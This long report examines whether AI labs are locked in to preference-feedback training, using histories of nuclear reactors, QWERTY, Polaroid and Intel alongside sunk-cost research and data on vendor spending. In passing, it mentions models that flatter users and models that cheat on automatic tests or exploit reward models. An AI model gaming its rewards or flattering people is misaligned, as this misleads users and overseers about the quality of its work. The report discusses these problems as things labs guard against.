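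American construction costs raise another difficulty for Cowan's explanation. In Arthur's model, each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter. Yet Gillespie and colleagues found that American reactors became slower and more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. Those completed after 1975 took on average more than twice as long as earlier ones. Tighter safety rules and larger, more complex designs probably account for some of this. Experience did improve how reactors ran. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) reports that reactors have produced a larger share of their maximum output in every decade since the 1970s. But companies placed most of the American orders before they had seen much benefit from anyone's experience, so their expectations about light water probably mattered more than any proven advantage.

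The reactor case is therefore good evidence that a head start can determine which technology an industry develops, but much weaker evidence that the industry chose the wrong one. At most, it is a second-degree case, in which nobody could have known at the time that another technology was better.

### The parallel with chat assistants

Labs refined preference feedback on requests that a contractor could judge by reading a few answers side by side. This was a bit like having enriched uranium on hand, because the original setting made the method's main requirement easy to meet. That requirement is harder to meet when a judge must evaluate thousands of steps of an agent's work. In both cases, the method also already had a working example and a group of specialists who had built their reputations on it when it was put to its new use.

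Nuclear power is least like AI training in how hard it is to switch technologies. An owner can't replace a reactor's moderator, and in August 2026, 46 operable reactors had started up more than 50 years earlier. But an AI lab can change its mix of training methods with each new model. Trying a new method is also cheaper for a lab, because a new reactor type needs a demonstration plant that takes years to build.

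Regulation is another difference. Nuclear Engineering International notes that licensing rules developed around light-water reactors, so a company proposing another type must meet requirements that do not fit its design. AI labs face no comparable licensing rules that favor preference feedback.

In one respect, an AI lab has less freedom to change methods than an electricity company had when choosing a reactor. The electricity company did not need a design that could also power submarines. A lab that changes its training to produce better agents usually wants the same model to stay good at chat, so the old use still limits its choices.

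### What the typing trials measured

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed example of lock-in. The economic historian Paul David introduced it to economists in his 1985 article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The layout was designed partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. But typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more people a reason to learn the layout. In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor of education, introduced a layout designed for speed, but hardly anyone adopted it. David cited US Navy trials from the 1940s in which efficiency gains repaid the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard within ten days of full-time work.

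Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the trials in *The Fable of the Keys* and found little to support that figure, which would mean employers had ignored an extraordinary bargain for 40 years. The navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and given 18 others more practice on QWERTY, but it measured the two groups' progress in different ways. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was also the navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and appears to have run the trials himself.

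A 1956 trial for the General Services Administration, which manages supplies for the US government, used a better comparison. Ten typists needed about 100 hours of practice on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed. A second group then received extra QWERTY training while the first group continued training on Dvorak's keyboard, and Dvorak's keyboard showed no advantage.

Later estimates lie between these extremes. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, timed eight experienced QWERTY typists on common pairs of letters and found Dvorak's layout 4.0% faster. This figure is only a rough guide to office work, which involves typing whole pages. The usability expert Donald Norman estimated the difference at about 10% from several studies.

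How long it takes to recover the time spent on retraining depends heavily on the size of the gain. Suppose an experienced typist spends 100 hours on retraining and ends up 4% faster. Every 100 hours of typing then yields four extra hours' worth of work, so it takes 2,500 hours to recover the time, or about two and a half years at 20 hours a week. With a 10% gain it takes 1,000 hours, or a little under a year. Both periods are far longer than ten days. An employer whose typists often leave could reasonably refuse to retrain them for a 4% gain but agree to do it for 10%.

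Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the critics' argument, disputes the claim that people get stuck with choices that are "no longer appropriate". The critics have largely won on that point, but they did less to challenge David's explanation of how QWERTY came to dominate. As Puffert notes, they argued that typewriter makers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but did not show that any did in the years that mattered.

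Claims that a new training method is better than preference feedback should face the same scrutiny. The extra practice for QWERTY typists corresponds to tuning the old method as much as the new one. A comparison that skips this tuning, or that only the new method's inventor has run, could easily repeat the navy's mistake.

Britain's coal wagons are a stronger case of harmful lock-in. British railways used very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. The railways could not simply replace the old wagons, because mining companies owned many of them and the law required the railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the mines and the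 railways. Whether this counts as a third-degree error depends on how much an earlier reform of ownership would have cost, which Scott did not estimate.

### Polaroid and Intel

A single firm controls its own equipment, so it does not have to negotiate with hundreds of wagon owners. Even so, Polaroid failed to switch, and Intel switched without its leaders having planned to.

Polaroid sold instant cameras cheaply and earned its profits on the film. In their 2000 study *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia*, the management scholars Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti found that Polaroid invested early in digital photography. The company set up an electronic imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 it was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging. It had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992 but didn't start selling the camera until 1996, when dozens of other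 firms were already in the market. The camera recorded 1.9 million pixels, compared with about 480,000 for most competitors' cameras, but Polaroid had little idea how to sell it.

Tripsas and Gavetti trace the delay to the firm belief of Polaroid's senior managers that customers wanted a physical print and that profits came from film. Digital cameras used no film, so the managers kept asking for products that would print. They also saw little reason to accept a 38% margin on electronic products when film earned about 70%. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

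Polaroid was held back by its theory of how it made money. Sunk costs alone don't explain the case, because the company had also spent heavily on digital technology. The theory wasn't foolish, since digital cameras never earned anything like the profits of instant film. But the case undermines an obvious defence of AI labs, that they fund research on alternatives to preference feedback. Polaroid's laboratory was ahead of most of its competitors while the company still made product decisions on the assumption that film would pay for everything. A lab could similarly publish good work on scalable oversight while making release decisions on the assumption that pleasing users was what counted.

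Intel began in 1968 as a maker of memory chips and dominated the early market for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory. Robert Burgelman's 1994 article *Fading Memories* describes how Intel left that market. Intel allocated its limited factory capacity by a rule that favoured the products with the highest profit margin per silicon wafer. In a hypothetical case where a wafer of memory chips earns $200 and a wafer of processors earns $1,000, Intel would fill the processor orders first and use the remaining capacity for memory. As Japanese competition drove down memory prices, middle managers who applied the rule shifted more and more capacity to processors. Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from about 83% in 1974 to about 1% in 1984.

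Intel's leaders decided to leave the DRAM business only in 1985, after the company's allocation rule had already led it to give up most of that business. Until then, they still thought of Intel as a memory company, and about a third of its research spending went to DRAM.

Intel and Polaroid both favored the product with the higher margin. That was the new product at Intel, which left its old business, and the old product at Polaroid, which kept its old one. Their different outcomes therefore don't show that Intel was more rational. Choosing by a measure such as margin helps a firm leave an old technology only when the replacement already does better on that measure.

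If a lab gave computing time to whichever training method most improved its models' test results, preference feedback would lose computing time whenever verifiable rewards, which are checked automatically, worked better. This would happen even if senior researchers remained attached to preference feedback. But the same rule would deny computing time to a scalable oversight method meant for systems that do not exist yet, because it could not improve any current score. A lab could therefore move quickly to verifiable rewards and still be slow to develop scalable oversight.

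### Why chosen cases cannot show how common lock-in is

These histories show several ways an early technology can persist. A technology with a head start can attract a whole industry's orders before anyone has good data. Divided ownership can keep inefficient equipment in use for decades, and managers' beliefs can hold back a product that the firm's engineers have already built. We can't tell from these cases how often firms get stuck, because historians did not pick them at random.

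Whether technical standards seem easy or hard to change can depend on which historical cases a writer chooses. *Why do we need social singularity?* supports its argument about lock-in with "emblematic cases" from the history of technology. Its example is the conflict over track widths in Britain, which it presents as settled by the Gauge Act of 1846. Puffert's longer history is more complicated. The Great Western Railway kept its wider track until 1892. North American railways had six widths in common use by the 1870s, but they quickly adopted a single standard once demand for long-distance traffic grew. Spain still has a non-standard width because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

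The resulting bias can be very large. Imagine 100 firms that all need to replace an old technology. Ninety do so within two years, and ten hold on too long. Business historians write about eight of the ten that held on, because a famous company's collapse makes a good story, but only two of the 90 that switched. Lock-in would then appear in 80% of the histories, though it affected only 10% of the firms. Prompt switches leave little to write about, and after a few years people may forget that the firm had a choice.

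Hindsight creates another bias, since a firm that refuses to switch only looks stuck if the new technology succeeds. In the 1970s many experts expected fast reactors, which can produce more fuel than they consume, to replace existing types. Soft Machines recounts that Britain's prototype at Dounreay never reached half of its intended output, and the fast reactor became a dead end in other countries too. An electricity company that kept its old reactors could have seemed stubborn in 1974 and would look sensible now, but nobody writes about it as a company that avoided lock-in.

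A fairer method would list every firm that faced the choice, regardless of outcome, and record how long each took to switch. The list of AI labs would be short. If 3 of 13 developers had switched unreasonably late, the observed rate would be 23%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 5% to 54%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the labs are independent, but they copy one another.

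## Experiments and field studies on sunk costs

Experiments can isolate the effect of past spending, which is not possible with a single company's history, such as Polaroid's. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have given two groups of people the same choice and told only one group that it had already spent money. Past spending often influences people's answers to questions about imaginary businesses. The effect is usually smaller, and sometimes disappears, when their own money or time is at stake.

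### The founding experiments

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play the financial executive of a company with falling earnings. The company had $10 million of research money for either its consumer or its industrial division. Half of the students chose the division themselves, and the other half read that an earlier executive had chosen it. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept declining, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that they gave to the division chosen first.

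| | Chosen division declined | Chosen division recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | 13.07 | 9.18 |
| Someone else made it | 9.43 | 8.35 |

In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen a division that then failed gave it $3.64 million more than students who were told someone else had chosen it. The company had already spent $10 million in every version, so the difference came from having made the choice, not from the amount spent. Staw argued that people put more money into a failing choice to justify having made it.

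In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly varied how much people paid for season tickets at a university theatre. The first 60 people who asked for one were charged either the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. The researchers left out six people who were buying as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

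This famous result is fairly weak. Each group had fewer than 20 people, the differences passed the usual statistical threshold only on a one-sided test, and a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 discount. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, also object that a higher price can make people expect a better product.

Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions supports this objection. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of these students, 54% chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning a free trip and choosing between the same two destinations, 51% picked the one worth $100. These students had spent nothing, so many people in the first version may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

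The largest effect came from a question about an airline company. Students imagined being its president, with $10 million budgeted for a plane that radar can't detect. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. 85% of the students chose to spend the last 10% of the money. In a second version, the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to build such a plane, and 17% said yes. When the story was about somebody else's company, the figures fell to 64% and 5%, so the earlier spending still made a difference of 59 percentage points, compared with 68 when students imagined being in charge.

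The question closest to an AI lab's situation is about a printing company whose owner has just spent $200,000, on delivery trucks in one version and on a new press in the other. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers a press for $10,000 that is 50% faster than the owner's current one and costs half as much to run. Among students told the company had bought trucks, 77% took the offer. Only 53% did when it had just bought a press, although the improvement was proportionally the same. Some who refused wrote that they already had a good, expensive press. Arkes and Blumer concluded that people avoid purchases that would make an earlier one look wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* later repeated three of Arkes's studies on that motive and reproduced the results of two.

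### Later tests with more people and real stakes

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results from research published between 1976 and 2013. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. For projects, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person with a sunk cost will be more willing to continue than a person without one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

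Results varied widely across the project studies. Their average has a standard error of 0.088 across 62 samples, which implies a spread of about 0.7 standard deviations between samples. If the results follow a bell curve, past spending would make people less willing to continue in roughly a quarter of such studies. Most of the research also used hypothetical scenarios and student participants. Only three samples were of non-students who knew economics well, so the average is a poor guide to how experienced managers behave.

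Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, reviewed research on escalation of commitment, where sunk costs are only one possible cause. Others include the wish to justify an earlier decision and the wish to finish a project that is nearly done. The airline question mixes sunk costs with the wish to finish, because the company that had spent money had also finished 90% of the plane.

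Experiments with real consequences have generally found less sunk-cost bias. In *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game in which they dug for treasure on an island or paid to move to another. Sunk-cost bias would have made players stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach. The researchers varied 11 features of the game and found a "surprisingly small" effect throughout. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) gave the same people hypothetical stories and an investment task. Participants showed the usual bias in the stories but the reverse in the task, where they were less likely to continue when the first stage had cost them more.

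Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran one of the largest tests. They sold 1,806 people a ticket to a paid counting task and set the price at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Everyone knew the possible prices in advance, so people had no reason to take a high price as a sign of the task's quality. Raising the price by $2 made people work 1.1 minutes longer on a task that took about 14 minutes, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person charged the higher price would work longer than one charged the lower price about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if price had no effect. The researchers then varied how long people had to watch an advertisement before 11,328 YouTube videos. A longer wait didn't make people watch more of the video overall, partly because more of them left before the video started.

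Field studies on whether people use things more when they have paid more for them have mostly found no effect either. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite three such studies, on water purification, mosquito nets and extra tutorials, and one exception in Ecuador, where pupils who had to pay for their uniforms attended school more. However, among the project decisions in Roth and colleagues' review, surveys and field studies showed larger effects than hypothetical stories did. The review included few such studies, though, and a survey of real projects can't easily separate the effect of past spending from that of a project's prospects.

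Replications have given mixed results. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, gave 821 Americans hypothetical choices and found that both money and time already spent on a project made people favour it. The original study had found this only for money. The result for time matters for AI labs because much of their investment in preference feedback is their researchers' time. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier evidence on mental effort as mixed.

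Staw's experiment has replicated less well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated it with 365 Polish speakers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021). Participants gave more money to the product line that was doing well, whether or not they had made the first decision. The researchers left out one step, in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first decision, and writing them down may have strengthened the students' commitment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings.

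### When it is rational to count past spending

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue that people often have good reasons to let past spending influence their decisions. Past spending can change what a person knows, what others expect of them and what they can still afford.

Information from failed attempts can justify continuing, as an invented example shows. A fault in a training method has six possible repairs, only one of which works, and the lab can't tell which. Each trial costs 10, and a working repair is worth 30. A lab that has tried nothing would need 3.5 trials on average, at a cost of 35, so it shouldn't start. A lab that has already ruled out four repairs needs only 1.5 more trials on average, at a cost of 15, so it should continue. An outsider would see the second lab spend 40 on four failures and keep going, which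 looks like escalation but is the right decision.

The answer changes if the fault might have no repair. Suppose there was an even chance at the start that none of the six would work. After four failures, the chance that one of the remaining two works is only 25%. Trying them would on average cost 18.75 and return 7.5, so the lab should stop. The same record of failure can justify continuing or stopping, depending on how likely the method is to be repairable at all. The disagreement over which of preference feedback's problems are tractable and which are fundamental is about this likelihood.

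Reputation can also justify persistence, because staff and business partners will hesitate to commit to a firm that abandons projects at the first difficulty. A limited budget can justify it too, since a firm that has spent most of its money may be able to finish an old project but not start a better one.

These reasons explain some behaviour outside the laboratory but not all the experimental results. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants a project's exact chance of success, so they could learn nothing more about it from past spending. Those participants still showed the effect. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the most convincing cases come from organisations and probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition. If so, experiments on individuals may do little to explain why organisations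 persist.

### Bank loans and basketball players

Banks are a good place to look for escalation, because a manager who approved a loan later has to decide whether to admit that it has gone bad. In a 1997 study of 132 California banks over nine years, Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found that banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. Turnover among board members had no such consistent effect. This is what one would expect if managers were reluctant to recognise losses on loans they had made.

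Another explanation is that new managers have a reason to write off doubtful loans quickly, because their predecessors get the blame and later results look better by comparison. If new managers write off too much, the difference between old and new managers exaggerates the old ones' bias. The study is still the best evidence that replacing the people in charge changes how an organisation treats its past decisions, even if it can't show whether the old or new managers judged the loans correctly.

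Professional basketball offers better data on performance. American teams take turns picking new players in an annual draft, and early picks are scarce and expensive. Once a player has joined, a coach who ignores sunk costs should judge him only on how well he plays. Staw and Hoang (1995) studied players drafted between 1980 and 1986 and found that early picks got more playing time than later picks with similar statistics. In his second season, a player got up to 23 fewer minutes for each place further down the draft. A difference of ten places would mean up to 230 fewer minutes, or about three minutes per game over an 82-game season.

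However, draft position also contains information. Scouts may have seen talent that doesn't yet show in the statistics, and a coach would be right to consider their judgement. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber (1999) re-examined the question with more controls for such explanations and still found an effect, though a weaker one. Daniel Leeds, Michael Leeds and Akira Motomura (2015) compared players picked just before and just after the cut-offs between groups of picks, such as the end of the first round. Players on either side of a cut-off should be almost equally talented, but teams commit more to those picked before it. They found no sign that teams gave the more expensive players extra playing time.

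Anyone studying AI labs faces the same difficulty as the basketball researchers and has far less data. A lab that has used preference feedback for years knows things about it that outsiders don't, and may keep using it because of what it knows.

### What reduces escalation

Teaching people about sunk costs does little to reduce their effect. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered the concept that semester, and to psychology students with and without an economics course. About a third of each group chose the more expensive trip. Roth and colleagues also found no significant benefit from familiarity with economics, though a few of the studies they reviewed did find one.

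Deciding in advance when to reconsider seems to work better. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) asked people to form a specific plan to stop and deliberate at a critical point. In three experiments, one on a standard escalation problem and two based on poker, people with such a plan were less likely to stay with a failing course. A stricter approach is to set a rule for when to stop. William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin (1997) tested several remedies on managers making simulated decisions about a failing new product. Committing to a rule in advance helped, as did bringing in a new decision-maker, but better information did not help much.

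A stopping rule works only if people can't reinterpret it later. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues (2012), people who were responsible for a decision judged the information they had gathered in a way that favoured reinvesting, which partly explained why they invested more. A rule that a lab will replace a method "if it stops working well" leaves much more room for such judgements than one that specifies a test, a score and a date.

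Estimates of how much a new decision-maker helps vary widely. In Staw's experiment, people who had inherited a failing choice gave it 28% less money than people who had made it, but in the Polish replication the difference was close to zero. In a working organisation, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* tested the advice to have different people make the first and later decisions, and found that it helped only under some conditions.

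Replacing the decision-maker may reduce escalation only if the newcomer does not already share the old preference. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Birgit Thurow-Kröning and Dieter Frey (2009) argued that people usually like the option they chose best, and that this preference, more than responsibility, leads them to reinvest. In their experiments, people who had not made the first decision but agreed with it also tended to escalate. New managers at a bank have no attachment to particular loans, but an AI lab that replaces the head of its preference-training team with that person's deputy may get someone with the same opinions.

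Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found in two experiments with innovation managers that having persisted too long with a bad project affects later escalation differently from having given up too early on a good one. A rule meant to prevent escalation should therefore also guard against giving up too early, because a lab that drops a method after every disappointing test will abandon methods that needed more time.

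### What the experiments imply for an AI lab

None of these studies involved AI labs, so applying their results to labs is inference. As a first step, the table estimates how much difference a bias of the measured size could make. It assumes that willingness to continue follows a bell curve and that past spending shifts everyone by the same amount. The smaller effect comes from the counting task and the larger from Roth and colleagues' average for projects.

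| Labs that would keep the old method if they had spent nothing on it | With an effect of 0.09 | With an effect of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 67% |
| 20% | 23% | 35% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 5% |

On these figures, sunk costs could tip a close decision, but few labs would reject a clearly better method. Over many close decisions, though, even a small bias could help keep rival methods underdeveloped.

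The sunk-cost effect is probably stronger when a lab's leaders invented or championed the old method. They are responsible for the choice, they prefer the method, and their reputations depend on it. Staw's result has replicated poorly, so their preference probably matters more than their responsibility. But inventors also tend to know a method's weaknesses best, which could make them quicker to see that it has reached its limits.

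Sunk costs should have a stronger influence when failures are ambiguous. In Arkes and Blumer's airline question, people with a sunk cost estimated the chance of success at 41%, compared with 34% among those without one, and such optimism is easier to maintain when results are vague. A failed software test leaves little to argue about, but a lab whose model flatters users can plausibly blame its data rather than its method.

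Roth and colleagues found that the sunk-cost effect on projects was stronger when a long time passed between the first investment and the later decision. This could weaken the effect at AI labs, because they train new models often and individual projects are short. It could also strengthen the effect, because a research programme that spans many models may build up commitment for years.

Staff turnover should weaken the sunk-cost effect if the new staff have not worked with preference-feedback training. People often move between AI labs, but many learned the same methods at their previous employers. These hires are not personally responsible for the lab's original choice, though they share its preference for those methods.

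Competition is the hardest feature to assess. A lab that keeps an inferior method risks losing customers to a rival, which should discourage escalation. Yet in the airline question, most people wanted to finish their plane even though a rival was already selling a better one. That question was hypothetical, and real companies can go bankrupt, so competition is probably a stronger corrective than the answers suggest. But it corrects only the faults that customers notice, so a lab may lose no business if preference feedback produces a model whose errors neither customers nor judges can detect.

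## What labs built around preference feedback and what can be reused

If the pipes and radiators in the earlier example of a family with an oil boiler work just as well with a heat pump, the family has to replace only the boiler. An AI lab that moves away from preference feedback can also keep some of what it has built, and the more it can keep, the less the move costs.

### Training software

In InstructGPT's training, a reward model scored the answers. The learner, the component that makes high-scoring answers more likely, uses only the scores, so a lab can replace the reward model with another source of scores.

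A learner that compares each answer's score with the group's average can use scores from a reward model or an automatic test. Suppose a model writes four answers and a reward model scores them 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 1.0, so the learner makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. If the prompt asks for computer code, an automatic test might instead give 1, 0, 0 and 1 for passes and failures. The average is then 0.5, and the same subtraction favours the first and fourth answers. Most of the computing also stays the same. *RL Environments*, an article on training costs, cites an estimate that about 80% of RLHF's computation goes to generating answers, which a lab has to do however they are scored.

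Multi-teacher distillation, a newer technique, requires slightly more change. A lab first trains several specialist models, for instance one for mathematics and one for coding. A general model then writes its own answers, and the specialist in the relevant subject scores each word, or part of a word, as

log(p_teacher / p_student),

where p_teacher and p_student are the probabilities that the specialist and the general model give to that word. If the general model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.8, the score is +0.47 and the word becomes more likely. If the specialist gives it only 0.1, the score is −1.61 and the word becomes less likely. InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the same comparison, with the starting model in the teacher's place, so preference-training software already contains much of the calculation.

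In June 2026 the researcher Finbarr Timbers was discussing how to build such a system with colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit lab. He said in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that building one takes an existing reinforcement-learning setup and some tweaks to the learner, and called this "quite straightforward".

Producing new scores is much harder than using them in training. For a coding task, a lab needs a copy of a software project, a safe place to run it, and tests that check whether a solution is correct. Labs call this setup an environment. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public pipeline that kept only 21,336 of 450,000 proposed code changes as usable tasks, under 5%. The lab also has to stop the model from cheating, such as by looking up a later version of the project that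 already contains the fix. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter and found that resistance to cheating was the respondents' most consistent concern about quality.

Code can also move from one product to another. According to *What just happened?*, whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let language models browse the internet. A researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to the author as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the preference training, and ChatGPT left out the unreliable browsing. This is one former insider's understanding, and outsiders can't check it against the code. If it is right, earlier work helped OpenAI launch a new product quickly. But both products used preference feedback, so the case doesn't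 show how easily a lab can change its source of rewards.

New labs no longer have to write all this software themselves. The company Prime Intellect offers an open-source library and a public collection of environments. Timbers suggested that a new lab could start with a rented training service such as Tinker. Lambert, his interviewer, said a customer could become "somewhat locked in" because the model would run most predictably on the system that trained it.

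### Comparison data and reward models

Old comparisons are probably the hardest asset to reuse. InstructGPT's 33,000 or so rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers the contractors ranked each time, but Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the current family of models. For example, a comparison from 2022 might pair a correct sum with an incorrect one. If the lab's current model never makes that mistake, it would learn little from the comparison. The lab needs to know which of two correct answers from the current model is better, and nobody has judged those yet.

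Lambert says a fairly small contract for comparisons costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks, with a new batch each week. Teams expect to throw away more of the early batches while they work out what to ask for, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If a team's software isn't ready when the data arrives, the data often goes stale. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of comparisons probably never contributed to a finished model, and regards this as a normal cost of business.

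This rapid ageing weakens the case for lock-in. A lab that must keep buying new comparisons loses little by stopping at almost any point, because it would soon have had to replace the old ones.

Reward models become outdated as the comparisons they were trained on do, but a lab can still use them to select good answers for further training. Lambert told Timbers that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning, and guessed that AI-generated preferences now play a bigger role than human ones. He had to guess because labs disclose so little. As of 2026, no developer had released an open model along with all of its human preference data and collection methods.

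Prompts stay useful longer than comparisons because a lab can give the same request for a legal summary to a new model and score the answers in a new way. Environments can also outlast a single model. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of websites for agents to practise on, at about $20,000 each, and can reuse them for future models. At that price, 300 copies would cost only $6 million. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that labs use each task in five training runs, though Mechanize sells such tasks and benefits if buyers think they last. But a task stops being useful once the model nearly always solves it, and Barber and Denain report that a lab might discard one when about 70% of attempts succeed.

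### Annotators and data vendors

Labs buy much of their human judgement from companies that recruit and manage the people who provide it. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, reported that there are no good statistics on this spending and relied on rough estimates from investors and industry insiders. The Information had firmer evidence for one vendor, Mercor, which recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Mercor's financial documents show that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, and that 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. The available figures for the labs' own budgets are mostly plans, such as those ForkLog reported for OpenAI.

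| What the figure covers | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs' spending on training data from human experts and annotators | 2025 | Over $10 billion | *Feeding the machine* |
| Revenue of Surge AI, a data vendor | 2024 | Over $1 billion | *Feeding the machine* |
| Revenue of Scale AI, a data vendor | 2024 | $870 million | *Feeding the machine* |
| The same, by a higher estimate | 2024 | Over $1.4 billion | Kourabi and Patel |
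| Mercor's gross revenue | First half of 2026 | $614 million | The Information |
| OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments | 2025 | About $1 billion | ForkLog |
| Spending on environments that Anthropic had discussed | The year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion | Barber and Denain |

Mercor has kept growing since. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026. In November, its chief executive announced new funding that valued the company at $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

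None of these figures shows how much labs spend on preference comparisons alone, because they also include other kinds of expert work or environments. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) puts OpenAI's research and development spending at about $19 billion that year, but no public breakdown shows the share for each training method. If OpenAI spent the $1 billion it had planned for experts and environments, that was about 5% of that research and development spending. Forecasts for later years conflict, though they may count different things. ForkLog reported that OpenAI expected spending on experts and environments to reach $8 billion by 2030, while PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast of $500 million a year for training data, falling later.

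Labs now buy much more than simple choices between answers. They commonly buy rubrics, which are checklists that another AI model can use to grade an answer. In OpenAI's published medical test, for example, an answer to a question about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for advice such as checking for a pulse and finding a defibrillator. People in the industry told The Verge that refining one rubric can take ten hours or more, and that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands for each training run. At $90 an hour, a rate that about a fifth of contractors at the vendor Labelbox exceed, 100,000 rubrics at ten hours each would cost $90 million. Rubrics still depend on human judgement, but experts write down their standards in advance and don't have to compare finished answers.

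Vendors have adapted to this demand. Barber and Denain list Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing among the companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, described a "significant increase" in requests for environments, according to *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*. But he told The Verge that demand for the older types of data keeps growing. Surge sells both, so he has an interest in this being true.

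Vendors can lose work suddenly. In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Rival labs moved their business elsewhere because they doubted that Scale was still neutral, though several later returned. Scale also had several rounds of layoffs. Appen, an Australian vendor that earned 80% of its revenue from five technology companies, lost 97% of its market value between August 2020 and late 2025. Mercor lost Meta's business after a data breach, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Other firms moved into data work from different businesses. Turing and Micro1 began as staffing agencies, and Pareto used to supply executive assistants. There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a lab cut annotators because it had given up preference feedback.

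Labs could leave Scale quickly because they all use several vendors and their contracts tend to last for weeks or months. These contracts are therefore a weak source of lock-in. But Lambert notes that good vendors have limited capacity and favour large customers, so a lab that cancelled its orders to try a new method might struggle to get the same service again if that method failed.

### Specialist staff and user tests

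The leading labs don't publish how many people work on preference feedback. *RL Environments* reports the best available figures, which are Lambert's estimates for Meta. He puts the cost of training after pretraining at $10–20 million for Llama 2 in 2023 and over $50 million for Llama 3.1 in 2024, when the team had about 200 people. Those people did much besides preference training. Lambert also told Timbers that the hardest decision to get labs to reveal is how they split computing between pretraining and later stages, because the split shows where they expect progress or think they are weak.

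Much of the staff's skill should carry over to other methods. Barber and Denain's interviewees found managing experts and checking their work harder than recruiting them, and anyone who has run a large comparison project has practice at both. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI processes contractors' work through a private platform called Feather and is building its own human-data team. The platform and the team should be useful whether contractors compare answers or write coding tasks. Experience tuning reward models is more specialised, but someone who has watched models exploit a reward model may be good at spotting how they could cheat on an automatic test.

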